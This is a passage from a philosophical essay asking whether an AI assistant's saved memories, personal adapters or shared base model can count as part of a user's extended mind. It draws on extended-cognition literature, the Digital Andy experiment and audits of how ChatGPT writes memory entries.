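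The table also responds to wording rather than meaning, so a rephrased question can miss a fact unless the system has stored that phrasing too. The model could not reliably combine two facts. After Li stored the name of a user's doctor and the doctor's employer, the model rarely worked out where the user's doctor worked. In tests of this kind, it succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time when the question did not end in the same words as the second stored fact.

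The most useful result for the claim about Ruth's mind comes from Li's comparison of the design with and without its shared adapter. Using the user's rows alone, the model answered 23 per cent of the indirect questions, and adding the shared adapter raised this to 44 per cent in the same run. The rows belong to one user and can be removed cleanly even though they work inside the network, so being inside the network does not make something shared. But the model answers only about half as many of these questions without the adapter, which all users share.

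### Whether consumer assistants use personal weights

None of the three companies says it gives each user her own weights. They describe memory as saved statements, summaries, topic files and searches through past chats. Li likewise reports that deployed systems mostly put a user's facts in the input or retrieve them when needed. According to Android Authority, Google says Gemini consults a user's Gmail and Photos to answer questions but is not trained on them.

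OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models unless the user opts out, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). This training changes the weights for everyone without giving Ruth any of her own. A company could be testing personal adapters privately, but nothing in the companies' descriptions of memory suggests it. To get the fourth item today, Ruth would probably have to train it herself on a model whose weights are public. So for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as of late 2026, the claim about extended minds is about stored records that the software turns into input for a shared model.

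## Whether the shared model can be left out

A provider can store Ruth's saved memories apart from the base model and switch them off for a single chat. That makes them a separate piece of the software, but Inga's brain has separable pieces too, and all of them may belong to her mind. To put Ruth's memories inside her mind and the model outside it, a defender of the claim needs an argument such as this one:

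1. Something outside a person's body is part of her mind only if it fits her in particular and she has taken up its contents, meaning that she has accepted them and relies on them.
2. The user-specific part of an assistant can meet this requirement. The walnut entry is about Ruth, she asked for it, and she acts on it.
3. The base model cannot meet it. The model is identical for every user and full of content that no user has endorsed.
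4. So the user-specific part can belong to a user's mind, and the base model cannot.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough to exclude the shared model from the user's mind, but premises 1 and 2 are not quite enough to include the user-specific part. Premise 1 gives only one requirement, and something can meet it while failing others. The defender must also assume that the user-specific part can meet the conditions on use, access and trust. Even then, premise 1 requires both fit and uptake, and each needs its own support.

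### The explosion of knowledge

The main reason to require uptake is that, without it, people would seem to count as knowing an implausible amount. Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, imagines that Otto buys a phone and finds that typing "MoMA New York" into a search engine gives him the address faster and more reliably than his notebook does, so he gets rid of the notebook. It would be strange to say that he has forgotten where the museum is. Ludwig also describes Laura, who turns to Wikipedia on her phone whenever her memory fails, and trusts what she finds. If Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs, Wikipedia seems to hold some of Laura's too. She would then know the birth dates of hundreds of thousands of people and the coordinates of islands she has never heard of.

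Ludwig calls this the explosion of knowledge, and he accepts one limit on it. Laura can find Darwin's year of birth at once because it is in the first sentence of the article. To learn that he became Secretary of the Geological Society in 1838, she would have to read a long text, which takes too much effort to count as easy access. So she would know a great many simple facts but would not deeply understand Darwin's work.

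With an AI assistant, much of that limit disappears. Laura could ask about the Geological Society and get the answer in one sentence. If habitual, trusting use were enough, she would believe nearly everything the model could tell her. *All the (many, many) things we know* (2014) similarly concludes that the extended mind thesis, combined with reliabilism, gives ordinary people "various forms of restricted omniscience". Reliabilism is the view that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Some users check what a model tells them, and so don't trust it in the required way, but premise 3 has to exclude the model for every user, including those who never check.

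A base model is also a less definite store than an encyclopedia. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the information in the weights as a frozen, lossy compression of the training data. The model has no entries to look up, and its answer may change when the user rewords her question. Otto's belief about the museum's location has a definite content, "53rd Street", before he opens the notebook, but it is hard to say what the user is supposed to have believed before she asked for much of what a model can produce. This seems a better reason to deny that the weights hold her standing beliefs than the number of facts involved.

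Ludwig argues that past endorsement can't justify the asymmetry, although its defenders usually rely on it. He changes the story so that Laura also edits Wikipedia, uploading large sets of data without remembering which articles she has changed. She happens to have updated the population of Tijuana but not that of Guadalajara. If past endorsement is necessary, she knows the population of Tijuana but not that of Guadalajara, even though she looks up both in the same way and trusts both equally. Clark and Chalmers wanted an external resource to count as part of the mind because of what it does now, and these two entries differ only in whether she once edited them.

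A historical requirement can be respectable in science. Biologists often sort species by ancestry because it explains much about how organisms differ. Ludwig considers this reply but finds no comparable benefit for psychology in treating the two cities differently. He thinks supporters of the extended mind may have to accept the explosion, which may be less absurd than it looks. The worry behind the asymmetry argument therefore comes from Ludwig's paper, but he rejects the argument's remedy.

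Ruth's case is close to Laura's. Suppose the assistant replies, "Leave out the walnuts and bake the cake at 180 degrees." The warning about walnuts depends on a saved memory and the temperature depends on the model's weights, but Ruth reads both in one sentence and acts on them without questioning either. She may not know they come from different sources. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that some participants thought an assistant's memory worked by training the shared model on their conversations.

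One present difference between the walnuts and the oven temperature might still help the defender. Ruth can edit the saved memory, while nothing she types during ordinary use changes the weights. Ludwig discusses David Kaplan's proposal that the boundaries of a cognitive system depend on mutual manipulability, roughly two-way influence between a component and the whole. Ludwig replies that this can't separate Wikipedia from Otto's notebook. Kaplan's proposal does better at separating a saved memory from fixed weights. But Ruth's question changes what the model computes on that occasion, so the proposal gives a reason to exclude the weights as a store but little reason to exclude the computation.

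The other difference is that Ruth knows herself. She would notice if the assistant wrongly told her that she loved walnuts, but she has no similar sense of the population of Guadalajara. Clark's *What 'Extended Me' knows* (2015) appeals to background checks of roughly this kind, which the brain makes without deliberate thought. But the ability to notice such errors can't be a requirement for something to be part of the mind, because Otto, with his failing memory, may have no expectation about where the museum is, and that is why the notebook matters to him.

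### Fitting one person

Premise 1 also requires the resource to fit one particular person. In *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, Heersmink (2014) adopts Kim Sterelny's spectrum of tools for thinking. At one end are interchangeable tools, such as most of the books in Sterelny's professional library, which could be replaced by other copies. He has individualized a few by underlining and commenting on them, which makes them more useful to him and less useful to others. A tool is entrenched when it has been individualized and the person has also adapted to it. Sterelny's annotated books aren't entrenched, because his working habits haven't adapted to them. Otto's notebook is entrenched, because its entries are for him alone and his daily routine depends on it.

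Ruth's custom instruction and saved memories are individualized, and they could become entrenched if she came to organize her days around them. The base model, like a newspaper, is interchangeable between users. Ruth has probably learned to phrase her requests so that this model handles them well, but its weights haven't changed to suit her. This is the reverse of Sterelny's relation to his annotated books, which he changed to suit himself without adapting to them.

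This is a real difference between the two parts of the assistant, but it supports premise 1 only if individualization is necessary for being part of a mind. Heersmink treats individualization as one of eight dimensions, all matters of degree, and says they are not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The others are information flow, reliability, durability, trust, the ease of using a thing, the ease of understanding its information, and the transformation of person and tool through use. Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, goes further and argues that some genuine cases of extended mind, such as the use of unfamiliar tools, fail Sterelny's criteria.

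The shared model even has an advantage over saved memory on the dimension of information flow. Information passes one way from a timetable to a traveller. It passes both ways between a shopper and a shopping list, since the shopper writes the list and later reads it, but the list doesn't change in between. When someone drafts a paper, each sentence on the page prompts the next change, and Heersmink regards this reciprocal flow as much tighter integration. A saved memory by itself resembles the shopping list. When Ruth works through six versions of a difficult letter with the assistant, the flow is reciprocal, and the model's computation produces the assistant's side of it.

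Heersmink gives his tablet computer as an example of a fairly individualized object. Its hardware is the same as everyone else's, and most of its applications would work for anyone, but his choice of applications, documents and websites makes the whole tablet his. He doesn't divide it into a personal part that might extend his mind and a standard part that cannot. Otto's notebook was presumably mass-produced too. If adding personal content to a standard object can make it part of an individualized whole, the fact that all users share the same weights is a weak reason to leave the weights out.

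### Two people and one notebook

Copies can be identical without anyone sharing them. If a million patients had the same model of implant, each would have her own, and no two minds would overlap. But one running copy of a base model on a provider's servers may serve Ruth and several strangers at once. A person who runs a downloaded model on her own computer has a copy to herself, with exactly the same weights. It would be surprising if moving the model from the server to her computer, with no change in how she used it, made it part of her mind. A defender who thinks the move makes no difference can't leave the model out on the grounds that users share a server.

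In Gertler's example, Otto and his twin Ingo share one notebook. She thinks the resulting overlap between their minds threatens "deep intuitions about privileged access and the distinctness of individual minds". A defender of the extended mind thesis could avoid the overlap by adding a rule that a resource counts as part of a mind only if it has one user.

The rule has an odd result. Suppose Otto has used his notebook alone for years, and then his brother Ingo starts secretly reading it and comes to depend on it. Otto's habits, his trust in the notebook and his walk to 53rd Street all stay the same, yet under the rule he would lose his extended beliefs because of what Ingo did. The reliance and endorsement conditions don't have this result, because each concerns one person's relation to the resource.

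Sharing the model may even help meet the condition on trust. Heersmink notes that people trust train timetables and dictionaries partly because so many others rely on them. He excludes Wikipedia, which changes constantly and whose authors' reputations are unknown. People presumably also trust a base model partly because it is popular, whether or not it deserves that trust.

The twins could also share the notebook without their minds overlapping, if Otto wrote in blue and trusted only the blue entries, and Ingo did the same in black. Providers similarly keep each user's saved memories in separate records on shared machines. So the defender can accept that users share an object and still hold that their beliefs are separate, as long as each user takes up only her own entries. The base model is excluded from the user's mind because nobody has taken up most of its contents, regardless of how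 many people use it. Premise 3 therefore again depends on the uptake requirement that Ludwig attacks.

### A file and its reader

Ruth's saved memories, such as "Allergic to walnuts," have no effect until a model processes them, for example when it writes her a recipe. So perhaps we should ask whether the file together with the model that reads it is part of Ruth's mind.

Being passive doesn't disqualify a file from being part of the user's mind. Some critics think the comparison between Inga and Otto fails because biological memory is active. *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?* reports Clark's answer that nobody would hesitate to count a passive store inside the head as part of a person's cognitive apparatus. But that answer assumes the rest of the apparatus is also that person's. *Enacting Media* says that, on the usual reading of Otto's case, his belief depends on a hybrid of brain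 and artifact. The notebook contains the entry, but Otto must be able to read English, see that the entry answers his question and turn left at the corner. With Ruth's file, the model does the first reading and much of the other work that Otto does himself.

Inga's memory suggests two ways to treat the model. Learning the museum's address left a lasting physical change in her brain, called a memory trace. Like Ruth's file, the trace can't do anything alone. Other brain processes have to reactivate it and combine it with her plans for the afternoon. Still, it is natural to say that Inga's belief about the museum is stored in the trace, since a different trace would have given her a different belief, while the same recall processes serve all her memories. A defender of the asymmetry can point to Ruth's file on the same grounds, because changing the file changes the stored content, while the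 model works the same way on everyone's file.

Inga's mind includes the processes she uses to recall her memories, as well as the memories themselves. Finding the memory that is relevant to a question and working out what follows from it are among the clearest examples of cognitive processes. The parity principle therefore supports counting the model in use as part of the user's mind at least as strongly as it supports counting the file.

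The defender might answer that Inga's recall serves only Inga. But suppose surgeons connected two sisters to a single mechanism of recall, which served them in turn, kept their memory traces separate, and gave each sister access only to her own. When the mechanism brought back a sister's own childhood, it would be hard to deny that she was remembering, or to say that this part of her remembering happened outside her mind because her sister would use the mechanism next. The case is fanciful, but a server handles Ruth's saved memories in a similar way.

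Ruth could easily bypass the model by opening the list of saved memories in her settings and reading it herself. The list would then work much like Otto's notebook. The case for leaving out the base model is therefore strongest when she uses her saved memories without the assistant's help.

### The leased implant

Legal ownership isn't a reason to leave out the base model either. Suppose Clark and Chalmers's Tetris player leases her neural implant from a company that still owns it. The implant rotates the falling shapes just as it would if she had bought it. If the rotation is part of her thinking when she owns the implant, it is also part of her thinking when she leases it. So a company's ownership of the base model doesn't exclude the model from Ruth's mind, and Ruth's rights over her data don't make the data part of her mind.

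Rowlands offers a better test of what belongs to a thinker, based on how a process is integrated rather than where it happens. In Ludwig's account, Rowlands uses the example of digestion. Digestive processes normally belong to the person whose body contains them, but they could take place in someone else's body and still be mine if they broke down my food and released the energy into me.

The same comparison can be extended to a resource that many people use. If one large external stomach served a whole village, a meal at a time, it wouldn't belong to any particular villager, but each act of digestion would belong to the person whose food it was and who got the energy. In the same way, the weights of a base model might belong to no user's mind, while the run that turns Ruth's question and her saved memories into an answer for her is part of her thinking. Ludwig doesn't think Rowlands's test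 excludes much, since Laura's use of Wikipedia seems as well integrated as Otto's use of his notebook.

The asymmetry between Ruth's file and the shared model looks plausible for extended states but doubtful for extended processes. What Ruth believes about her allergies while she sleeps could be in her file, and it isn't in the model's weights. But when the assistant is answering her, both the file and the model are involved, and the model does most of the processing.

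### Whether the model is like a language

The defender's best reply is that a thing can be necessary for thinking without being part of it. Otto's entries would be meaningless without English, which he didn't invent and which hundreds of millions of people use, yet nobody concludes that English is part of his mind. On this view, the shared base model is an enabling condition. Ruth's file depends on it, as the notebook depends on English and the server on electricity, but the model stays outside every user's mind.

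Comparing the model to a language works well for some of what it does. If Ruth asks, "What am I allergic to?", and the assistant answers "Walnuts", the model has done little more than make a stored sentence available. The comparison is much less convincing for her question about Friday's baking, because the assistant has to recognize that her allergy and a colleague's avoidance of eggs are relevant, infer that most of the usual cakes are out, choose a recipe and write it down in grams. English doesn't select, infer or compose anything. If Otto had a companion who read the notebook for him, decided which entries mattered, worked out a plan and told him the result, no one would compare the companion to a language.

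Heersmink compares three ways of doing arithmetic that divide the work differently between person and tool. With pen and paper, the person does most of the calculation mentally and the page holds the intermediate results. With an abacus, moving the beads is part of the calculation, so person and tool carry it out together. With a pocket calculator, the person enters the numbers and the device does the rest. A saved memory is like the page, but the base model is like the calculator. The analogy with language wrongly treats the model as if it left most of the work to the person.

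The analogy is also weak because "English" can mean either a set of public conventions or a person's ability to use them. The conventions are outside Otto's mind, but his ability to read is surely part of it, and Heersmink describes how years of using a public language transform the brain that learns it. The model uses its ability to process English to interpret the entries in Ruth's file before she sees any reply. That ability corresponds to Otto's ability to read, not to the conventions of English. The comparison therefore suggests that some of the work done in Otto's mind is done in the model in Ruth's case.

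A defender could instead argue that the model is too much like a thinker to be part of someone else. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and argue that the models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. If a model has a mind of its own, Ruth's use of it is more like consulting an adviser than remembering. This argument wouldn't settle the matter, because Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could hold some of someone's beliefs for them. It would also replace premise 3 with a more contested reason for leaving the model out.

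### The rival verdicts

Clark seems inclined to include more than the file. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that incorporate non-biological resources, and he applies this to human collaboration with AI. The paper's abstract doesn't distinguish shared weights from personal memories, so it isn't evidence that he considered the asymmetry and rejected it. According to *New Scientist*, he also worries that people who extend themselves with generative AI become vulnerable if the service is unavailable. That worry would make most sense if the whole service, and not only the user's notes, extended the mind.

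Noller (2025) is more explicit in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* ("4E" stands for embodied, embedded, enactive and extended). He calls language models constitutive elements of extended human sense-making, rather than artificial agents or mere tools, because they respond in language and become part of how people set purposes and act. He also reports that critics find such accounts too optimistic. One of them, Haraldsen, argues that many digital systems serve commercial interests that conflict with those of the people who incorporate them into their thinking.

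Noller's argument shows at most that people and models form systems that think or act together. Calling such a system one person's mind is a further claim. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes two relevant research traditions. Extended-mind theory is about when a resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, while the theory of distributed cognition is about how people and artifacts coordinate their work. A ship's crew can use a chart table to navigate together without the table being part of the captain's mind. Likewise, Ruth, her file and the model might together form a cognitive system that doesn't belong to any one person.

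Clark has a principle under which the loop could still be Ruth's. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him as saying that the organism, and within it the brain, "remains the core and currently the most active element". That is obviously true when the tool is a notebook, but it may not be when an assistant writes the letter and Ruth only nods at it. The same article proposes that people could sometimes be the extension and a machine the centre. Engineers already apply Otto's conditions with a machine at the centre. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) uses them to ask when a store of data becomes part of an AI agent's own working memory. A store inside the agent's process, which responds in about 100 microseconds, is eligible, while a store across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds, is an external tool. On this approach, there might be a competing case for counting Ruth's saved memories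 as part of the assistant, since it uses them more directly than she does.

Other philosophers would exclude both the file and the model. Gertler does, because she limits the mind to conscious states. A less drastic option is to tighten the conditions for extended minds. *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* (2020) allows that the extended mind thesis may be true, but argues that the conditions are far stricter than its supporters claim, so extended minds would not be as common as many of them suggest. The file and the model would then both be aids to Ruth's thinking. This view is simple and avoids the explosion of knowledge entirely, but it implies that Otto only consults a tool, or at least that most people like him do.

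The view that only the user-specific part belongs to the user's mind is the hardest of these positions to defend in its general form. Its conditions must be loose enough to include the file, so it needs a further reason to exclude the model. The number of users, legal ownership and the comparison with language don't provide one. A narrower version, limited to standing beliefs, is easier to defend. Ruth's file contains definite statements about her that she can accept, correct and rely on, and the weights contain nothing comparable that could be her standing belief before she asks. So the file could hold some of her beliefs although the weights hold none. That reason no longer excludes the model once the assistant begins to work on her question.

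## Who reads the memory and who calls it up

Otto decides when to open his notebook, and he reads it himself. When Ruth asks her assistant what to bake for her team on Friday, the provider's software determines when to retrieve the memory, and the model reads it in the sense that the stored words affect what it writes. Ruth sees a recipe without walnuts, but not the stored words that influenced it.

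The file could therefore be the assistant's memory of Ruth rather than Ruth's own memory. A doctor's note that a patient is allergic to penicillin may save her life, but it does so by guiding the doctor. If she has forgotten the allergy, the note doesn't mean that she remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that a belief is whatever plays the right role in guiding someone. On that view, an entry that guides the assistant may play that role for the assistant instead of Ruth.

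### Digital Andy

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, examined Digital Andy, a system that retrieves text in much the same way, from a store of Clark's own writings. They asked whether a language model, rather than its user, forms an extended system with an outside store of text, as Otto does with his notebook.

They collected 58 of Clark's publications (7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited works), which came to 979,769 words without the notes and reference lists. They divided this text twice, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections. An OpenAI model converted each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings got similar lists. When someone types a question, an ordinary program, the Digital Andy App, has it converted in the same way and finds the pieces whose numbers are closest. The program then sends the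 question and those pieces to a GPT-3.5 model, with an instruction to use the pieces.

In December 2023 they put 20 questions about Clark's work to the model under four conditions. The answers to "Who is Otto?" show how the conditions differed:

| Text retrieved from Clark's works | Instruction to the model | Answer to "Who is Otto?" |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 closest paragraphs | Impersonate Clark | The man with the notebook |
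| The 5 closest sections | Impersonate Clark | The man with the notebook |
| None | Be a helpful assistant | A remark on the Germanic origins of the name |
| None | Impersonate Clark | The man with the notebook |

Smart and colleagues judged the answers informally and used only the first answer to each question. On the 20 questions, it made little difference whether the App retrieved paragraphs or sections. But when they also asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, only the paragraph search found the mention of her, because the numbers that represent a long section blur its details. In the same way, a search could miss Ruth's passing remark about a colleague who doesn't eat eggs if the remark is stored as part of a long chat.

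GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Smart and colleagues report that the system works just as well with GPT-4o, which newer models have also overtaken. Their philosophical argument depends less on the quality of the answers than on where the information was and which component retrieved it.

### The redundancy problem

The model did surprisingly well without retrieval when it was instructed to impersonate Clark. It could identify Otto, so its training data presumably included Clark's ideas. Otto, by contrast, needs his notebook because his brain doesn't hold the museum's address. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem. If the store repeats what the model already has, it is less clear that the store is part of the model's memory.

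They answer with a new version of Inga, who remembers the address but gets into the habit of using a notebook as Otto does. They see no reason to treat her use of it differently from his just because she could have managed without it. Someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper in the same way whether or not she could do it in her head. It would matter if Inga looked up the address and then ignored it in favour of her own recollection. The model did seem to use what it received. Its answer about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle for the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, included the theory only with retrieval.

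The problem arose only because Clark is famous, and Smart and colleagues point out that a store of private material would avoid it. The base model learned nothing about Ruth's diet in training. But the saved memory still duplicates what Ruth herself remembers, since she has known for years that she can't eat walnuts. By the argument about Inga, this doesn't disqualify the saved memory, as long as Ruth relies on it. If she still checks every recipe for walnuts herself, she is relying on her own memory instead. Better candidates are things she has stopped trying to remember, such as which supplier she rejected in March and why.

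### The agency problem

Otto looks in his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but the language model in Digital Andy never looks anything up. The App takes the question, searches the store, sends the model a prompt, receives the answer and displays it. Since the App starts and finishes the process, it is unclear why the store should count as an extension of the model, when one could as easily call the model an extension of the App. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem and conclude from it that Digital Andy is not an extended system.

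In a footnote, they attribute this conclusion to the lead author, Paul Smart, and say they don't all agree about how much the agency problem matters. So it would be a mistake to cite the paper as Clark's own view.

They also describe a solution called active retrieval, in which the model itself starts a search when it is likely to answer badly from its weights alone. This was a research technique when they built Digital Andy, but consumer assistants now do something similar, as when Claude searches a user's old chats. The objection to extended language models is therefore weaker than it was in 2023.

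Ruth doesn't start the retrieval, and in one way she is further from the stored text than the model in Digital Andy was. That model received the retrieved passages, whereas Ruth receives only what a model has written with their help. But she fits the usual examples of extended minds better than that model does. Smart and colleagues say that in those examples, a particular individual sets the process going and the process then affects that individual. Ruth wants to bake something, asks a question, gets a recipe and bakes it. The process begins and ends with her, even though she never decides to consult the entry about walnuts.

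Active retrieval solves the agency problem for the model but makes it worse for the user. A model that looks up its notes on Ruth when it needs them is a lot like Otto consulting his notebook, and Ruth is more like the museum his notes are about. As assistants decide more of what to retrieve, it becomes more natural to describe the file as the assistant's memory.

### State, description and imitation

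Part of the difficulty is that an assistant can hold three different things that people loosely call "Ruth's". The first is a state of Ruth, such as a belief that guides what she does. The second is a description of Ruth, which anyone can have and which may be false. The third is an imitation of Ruth, which produces the sort of sentences she would produce.

Saved memories and profiles consist largely of statements about the user, because their purpose is to tell an assistant who it is dealing with. Even a long and accurate profile may be no closer to being part of the user's mind than a good biography would be. For example, Ruth's neighbour and doctor can both believe that she is allergic to walnuts, and the statement becomes Ruth's own belief only if it guides her. The fact that it is about her doesn't make it her belief, since most of a person's beliefs are about other things, as Otto's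 entry is about a museum.

Descriptions of mental states are especially easy to confuse with the states themselves. Suppose the line in Ruth's profile, "doubts her career choices", is correct. Her doubt shows when she lies awake on Sundays and when she searches for other jobs. If the line disappeared, she would doubt just as much, because the line only describes her doubt. But if her notes on the rejected supplier disappeared, she might no longer know why she had rejected him, so the notes could be part of what she knows.

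An adapter trained on Ruth's emails imitates her. Companies and some academics call language models that mimic a particular person "digital twins", a term from engineering, where it means a computer model that sensors keep up to date with the physical system it represents. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, point out that a car's dashboard display meets this definition but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however precise it is.

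Annoni and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "twin" when the original is a person. On the behaviourist interpretation, the system only has to produce answers that people who know her would take for hers. The representational interpretation also requires access to the facts, memories and experiences that shaped her, and consistent conduct across her work, friendships and private life. The phenomenal interpretation adds conscious experience like hers. They argue that current personalised models fail on all three.

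Their main evidence on the behaviourist interpretation is an experiment with a GPT-3 model further trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. Researchers asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. According to Annoni and colleagues, experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell his answers from the model's. Smart and colleagues call the same experiment "reasonably successful". GPT-3 is even older than the model behind Digital Andy, so the result is weak evidence about how well a current model could imitate Ruth's emails.

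The argument about the representational interpretation is stronger because it doesn't depend on one model. A system trained only on the philosopher Derek Parfit's books might produce arguments like his but have no information about his passion for photography. It might still correctly predict that he liked taking photographs, based only on the fact that many people of his background do. A real twin's answer would have to come from something like his memories of photographing Venice. Annoni and colleagues also object that a trained model stays fixed while the person keeps changing. This seems less serious, because a provider could retrain Ruth's adapter every month.

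But whether an adapter could pass as Ruth's twin hardly matters to whether it is part of her mind. As Annoni and colleagues note, two children can have the same bicycle, meaning two bicycles of one kind, or the same mother, meaning one woman. Twins are the same only in the way the bicycles are, so even a perfect twin of Ruth would be a second individual, and resembling her would not make it part of her. A part of a mind doesn't have to resemble the whole either, as with Otto's notebook, which doesn't sound like Otto.

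The adapter's role is again what matters. If Ruth drafts her letters with it every day, correcting a phrase here and there, it might be part of her ability to write them, much as a practised tool can be part of a skill. If a colleague uses it to answer her email while she is on holiday, it only imitates her. Annoni and colleagues suggest role-play as a more honest description of such systems, which perform a person as an actor performs a character. That description fits the colleague's use better than Ruth's.

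### Retrieval that nobody asked for

The agency problem seems to prove too much, because people also remember things without trying to. When Ruth sees a recipe, she may think at once of her allergy, though she doesn't run the search in her brain or know how it works. Clark and Chalmers point out that memory retrieval is a cognitive process even though it goes on largely outside consciousness. We would still call the memory of the allergy Ruth's own, and not just information her brain holds about her. So it isn't fair to ask a defender of the extended mind to show that the user starts every retrieval.

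The defender can also point out that people rely on each other to retrieve information. Smart and colleagues consider a version of the story in which a man named George looks things up for Otto. If George responds to Otto's requests, or follows what Otto is doing closely enough to anticipate what he needs, they think Otto might still have the beliefs, because ascribing them to him would still explain and predict what he does. They also put the general question to Digital Andy, and its answer favoured extension too, but this adds little because the system draws on Clark's own books.

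Clark and Chalmers found a real case in the *New York Times*. John Wooden, an American basketball coach, rarely remembered names, so his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one, recognised people for him in the crowded hotel lobbies at 36 consecutive national championship finals. She must often have supplied a name before he asked for it. The names were certainly in her memory, but they may also have been among his beliefs if Clark and Chalmers are right about closely interdependent couples. Similarly, a file may be the assistant's memory of Ruth, but that doesn't by itself rule out its being Ruth's memory too.

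George and Nell Wooden count as good retrievers because they serve the aims of the person they help. A provider's software may also serve other aims, such as keeping people on the service. Clowes (2020), in *The Internet Extended Person*, gives the example of a Google Photos feature that shows users pictures from the same date in earlier years without their asking. He says it favours pictures that have already attracted attention, often from the user's friends. Other people's clicks therefore affect which days the user is reminded of.

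Clowes, who also co-wrote the Digital Andy paper, calls a system an exoself if it is a real extension of the person, and a doppelganger if people depend on it as though it were part of them while it undermines their control over their own lives. He tells them apart by asking whether the user can examine how the system influences her and then accept, change or reject that influence. He acknowledges that people can't inspect the workings of their own brains either. A tool that its user had to examine all the time would also be useless as an extension of her mind. He therefore wants the system to be easy to use without thinking about it, but open to inspection when she needs to reflect. He adds that people can develop a feel for an opaque system by watching how it tends to prompt them over time.

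This demanding test is for whether something is part of the person. Clowes explicitly allows that something can meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions and belong to someone's mind without helping to make her the person she is. So hidden retrieval alone doesn't show that an entry is outside Ruth's mind, though hiding the retrieval does make it harder for her to know whether the software is working for her as George works for Otto.

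A user can also decide in advance when she wants to be reminded of something. Clowes mentions people who set a fitness tracker to alert them when they have walked too little. Ruth could write a custom instruction such as "Whenever I plan food for the team, remind me who can't eat what." The software would still determine when to remind her, but it would be following her instruction. This is much closer to Otto's case than a system that selects memories by rules she has never seen.

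### What would count in the user's favour

Suppose Ruth has forgotten the old chat about the colleague who avoids eggs. The assistant finds it and gives her a cake recipe without eggs, but doesn't mention the chat. Ruth bakes a cake the colleague can eat, just as she would if she believed that the colleague avoided eggs. But she couldn't explain why the cake has no eggs, and on the way to work she might buy the same colleague meringues, which contain egg.

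A belief is available for more than one purpose. Inga can use hers to walk to the museum, direct a tourist or choose a nearby restaurant. The stored remark about eggs affected one recipe and was no use to Ruth in the shop. So for a memory to count as her belief, Ruth has to rely on its content, not just be influenced by it through the assistant's replies. Normally this means that the reply tells her the content or that she knows she can get it.

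It therefore matters a great deal whether Ruth can call the memory up at will. If she can ask, "Does anyone on my team avoid any foods?" and reliably get the answer, she can use the information for shopping and restaurant bookings as well as for baking. Clark and Chalmers say they might become reluctant to ascribe a belief to someone who could retrieve it only with a psychotherapist's help. An assistant that finds the remark about eggs only when Ruth happens to phrase her question the right way is nearer to that case than to Otto's. As with her own memories, she doesn't have to call up every one herself, as long as she could.

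If the memory is part of Ruth's mind, she should also act differently without it. The easiest way to check is to switch it off for a week. If the only change is that the assistant's answers get longer, the instruction "Keep answers short" was guiding the assistant, not her. If she orders from the supplier she rejected in March, the missing notes had been guiding her. This test is too weak to use alone, because a patient's life would also go differently without her doctor's records, which aren't part of her mind.

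The notes on the supplier do well on all these points if Ruth consults them through the assistant, acts on what she learns and has kept no other record. The walnut entry does less well, since she would avoid walnuts anyway. The line "Doubts her career choices" might change her life more than either, by making the assistant's advice about a job offer a little more encouraging. But she doesn't know the line exists, can't rely on what it says and might not find it if she asked. It would influence her decision the way a friend's unspoken opinion of her might.

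## Who wrote the memory and whether the user endorses it

Otto wrote every entry in his notebook and believed each one when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition reflects this. It requires that the person consciously endorsed the information at some point and that the information is in the store because of that endorsement. Custom instructions easily meet both requirements. Ruth typed "Keep answers short and give weights in grams" because she wanted that, and the sentence is in her settings because she typed it.

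An entry that the software wrote isn't automatically one that Ruth endorses. It may repeat something she told the assistant, or it may be a conclusion she has never considered. To find out, someone would have to compare the entry with what she wrote and ask her whether she meant it. The need to check would matter little if the software rarely wrote entries.

### Two audits of ChatGPT's saved memories

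Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States. The users had obtained their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", which leaves a trace in the chat history. Dash and colleagues linked each trace to the preceding user message. They found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

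Dash and colleagues searched the messages for trigger words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory" to see who had asked for these entries. Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a message with such a request, and only 25 users had ever made one. The researchers attribute the other 96 per cent to ChatGPT's own initiative. This search misses requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegan". The trigger words they list are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages.

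A larger audit from September 2026 dealt with the language problem. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) searched the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches so that misspelt requests would count. It found 7,051 memory updates from 766 users and classed 95.36 per cent as automatic. Both audits could miss unusually worded requests, but it is reassuring that they found almost the same result in such different groups of users.

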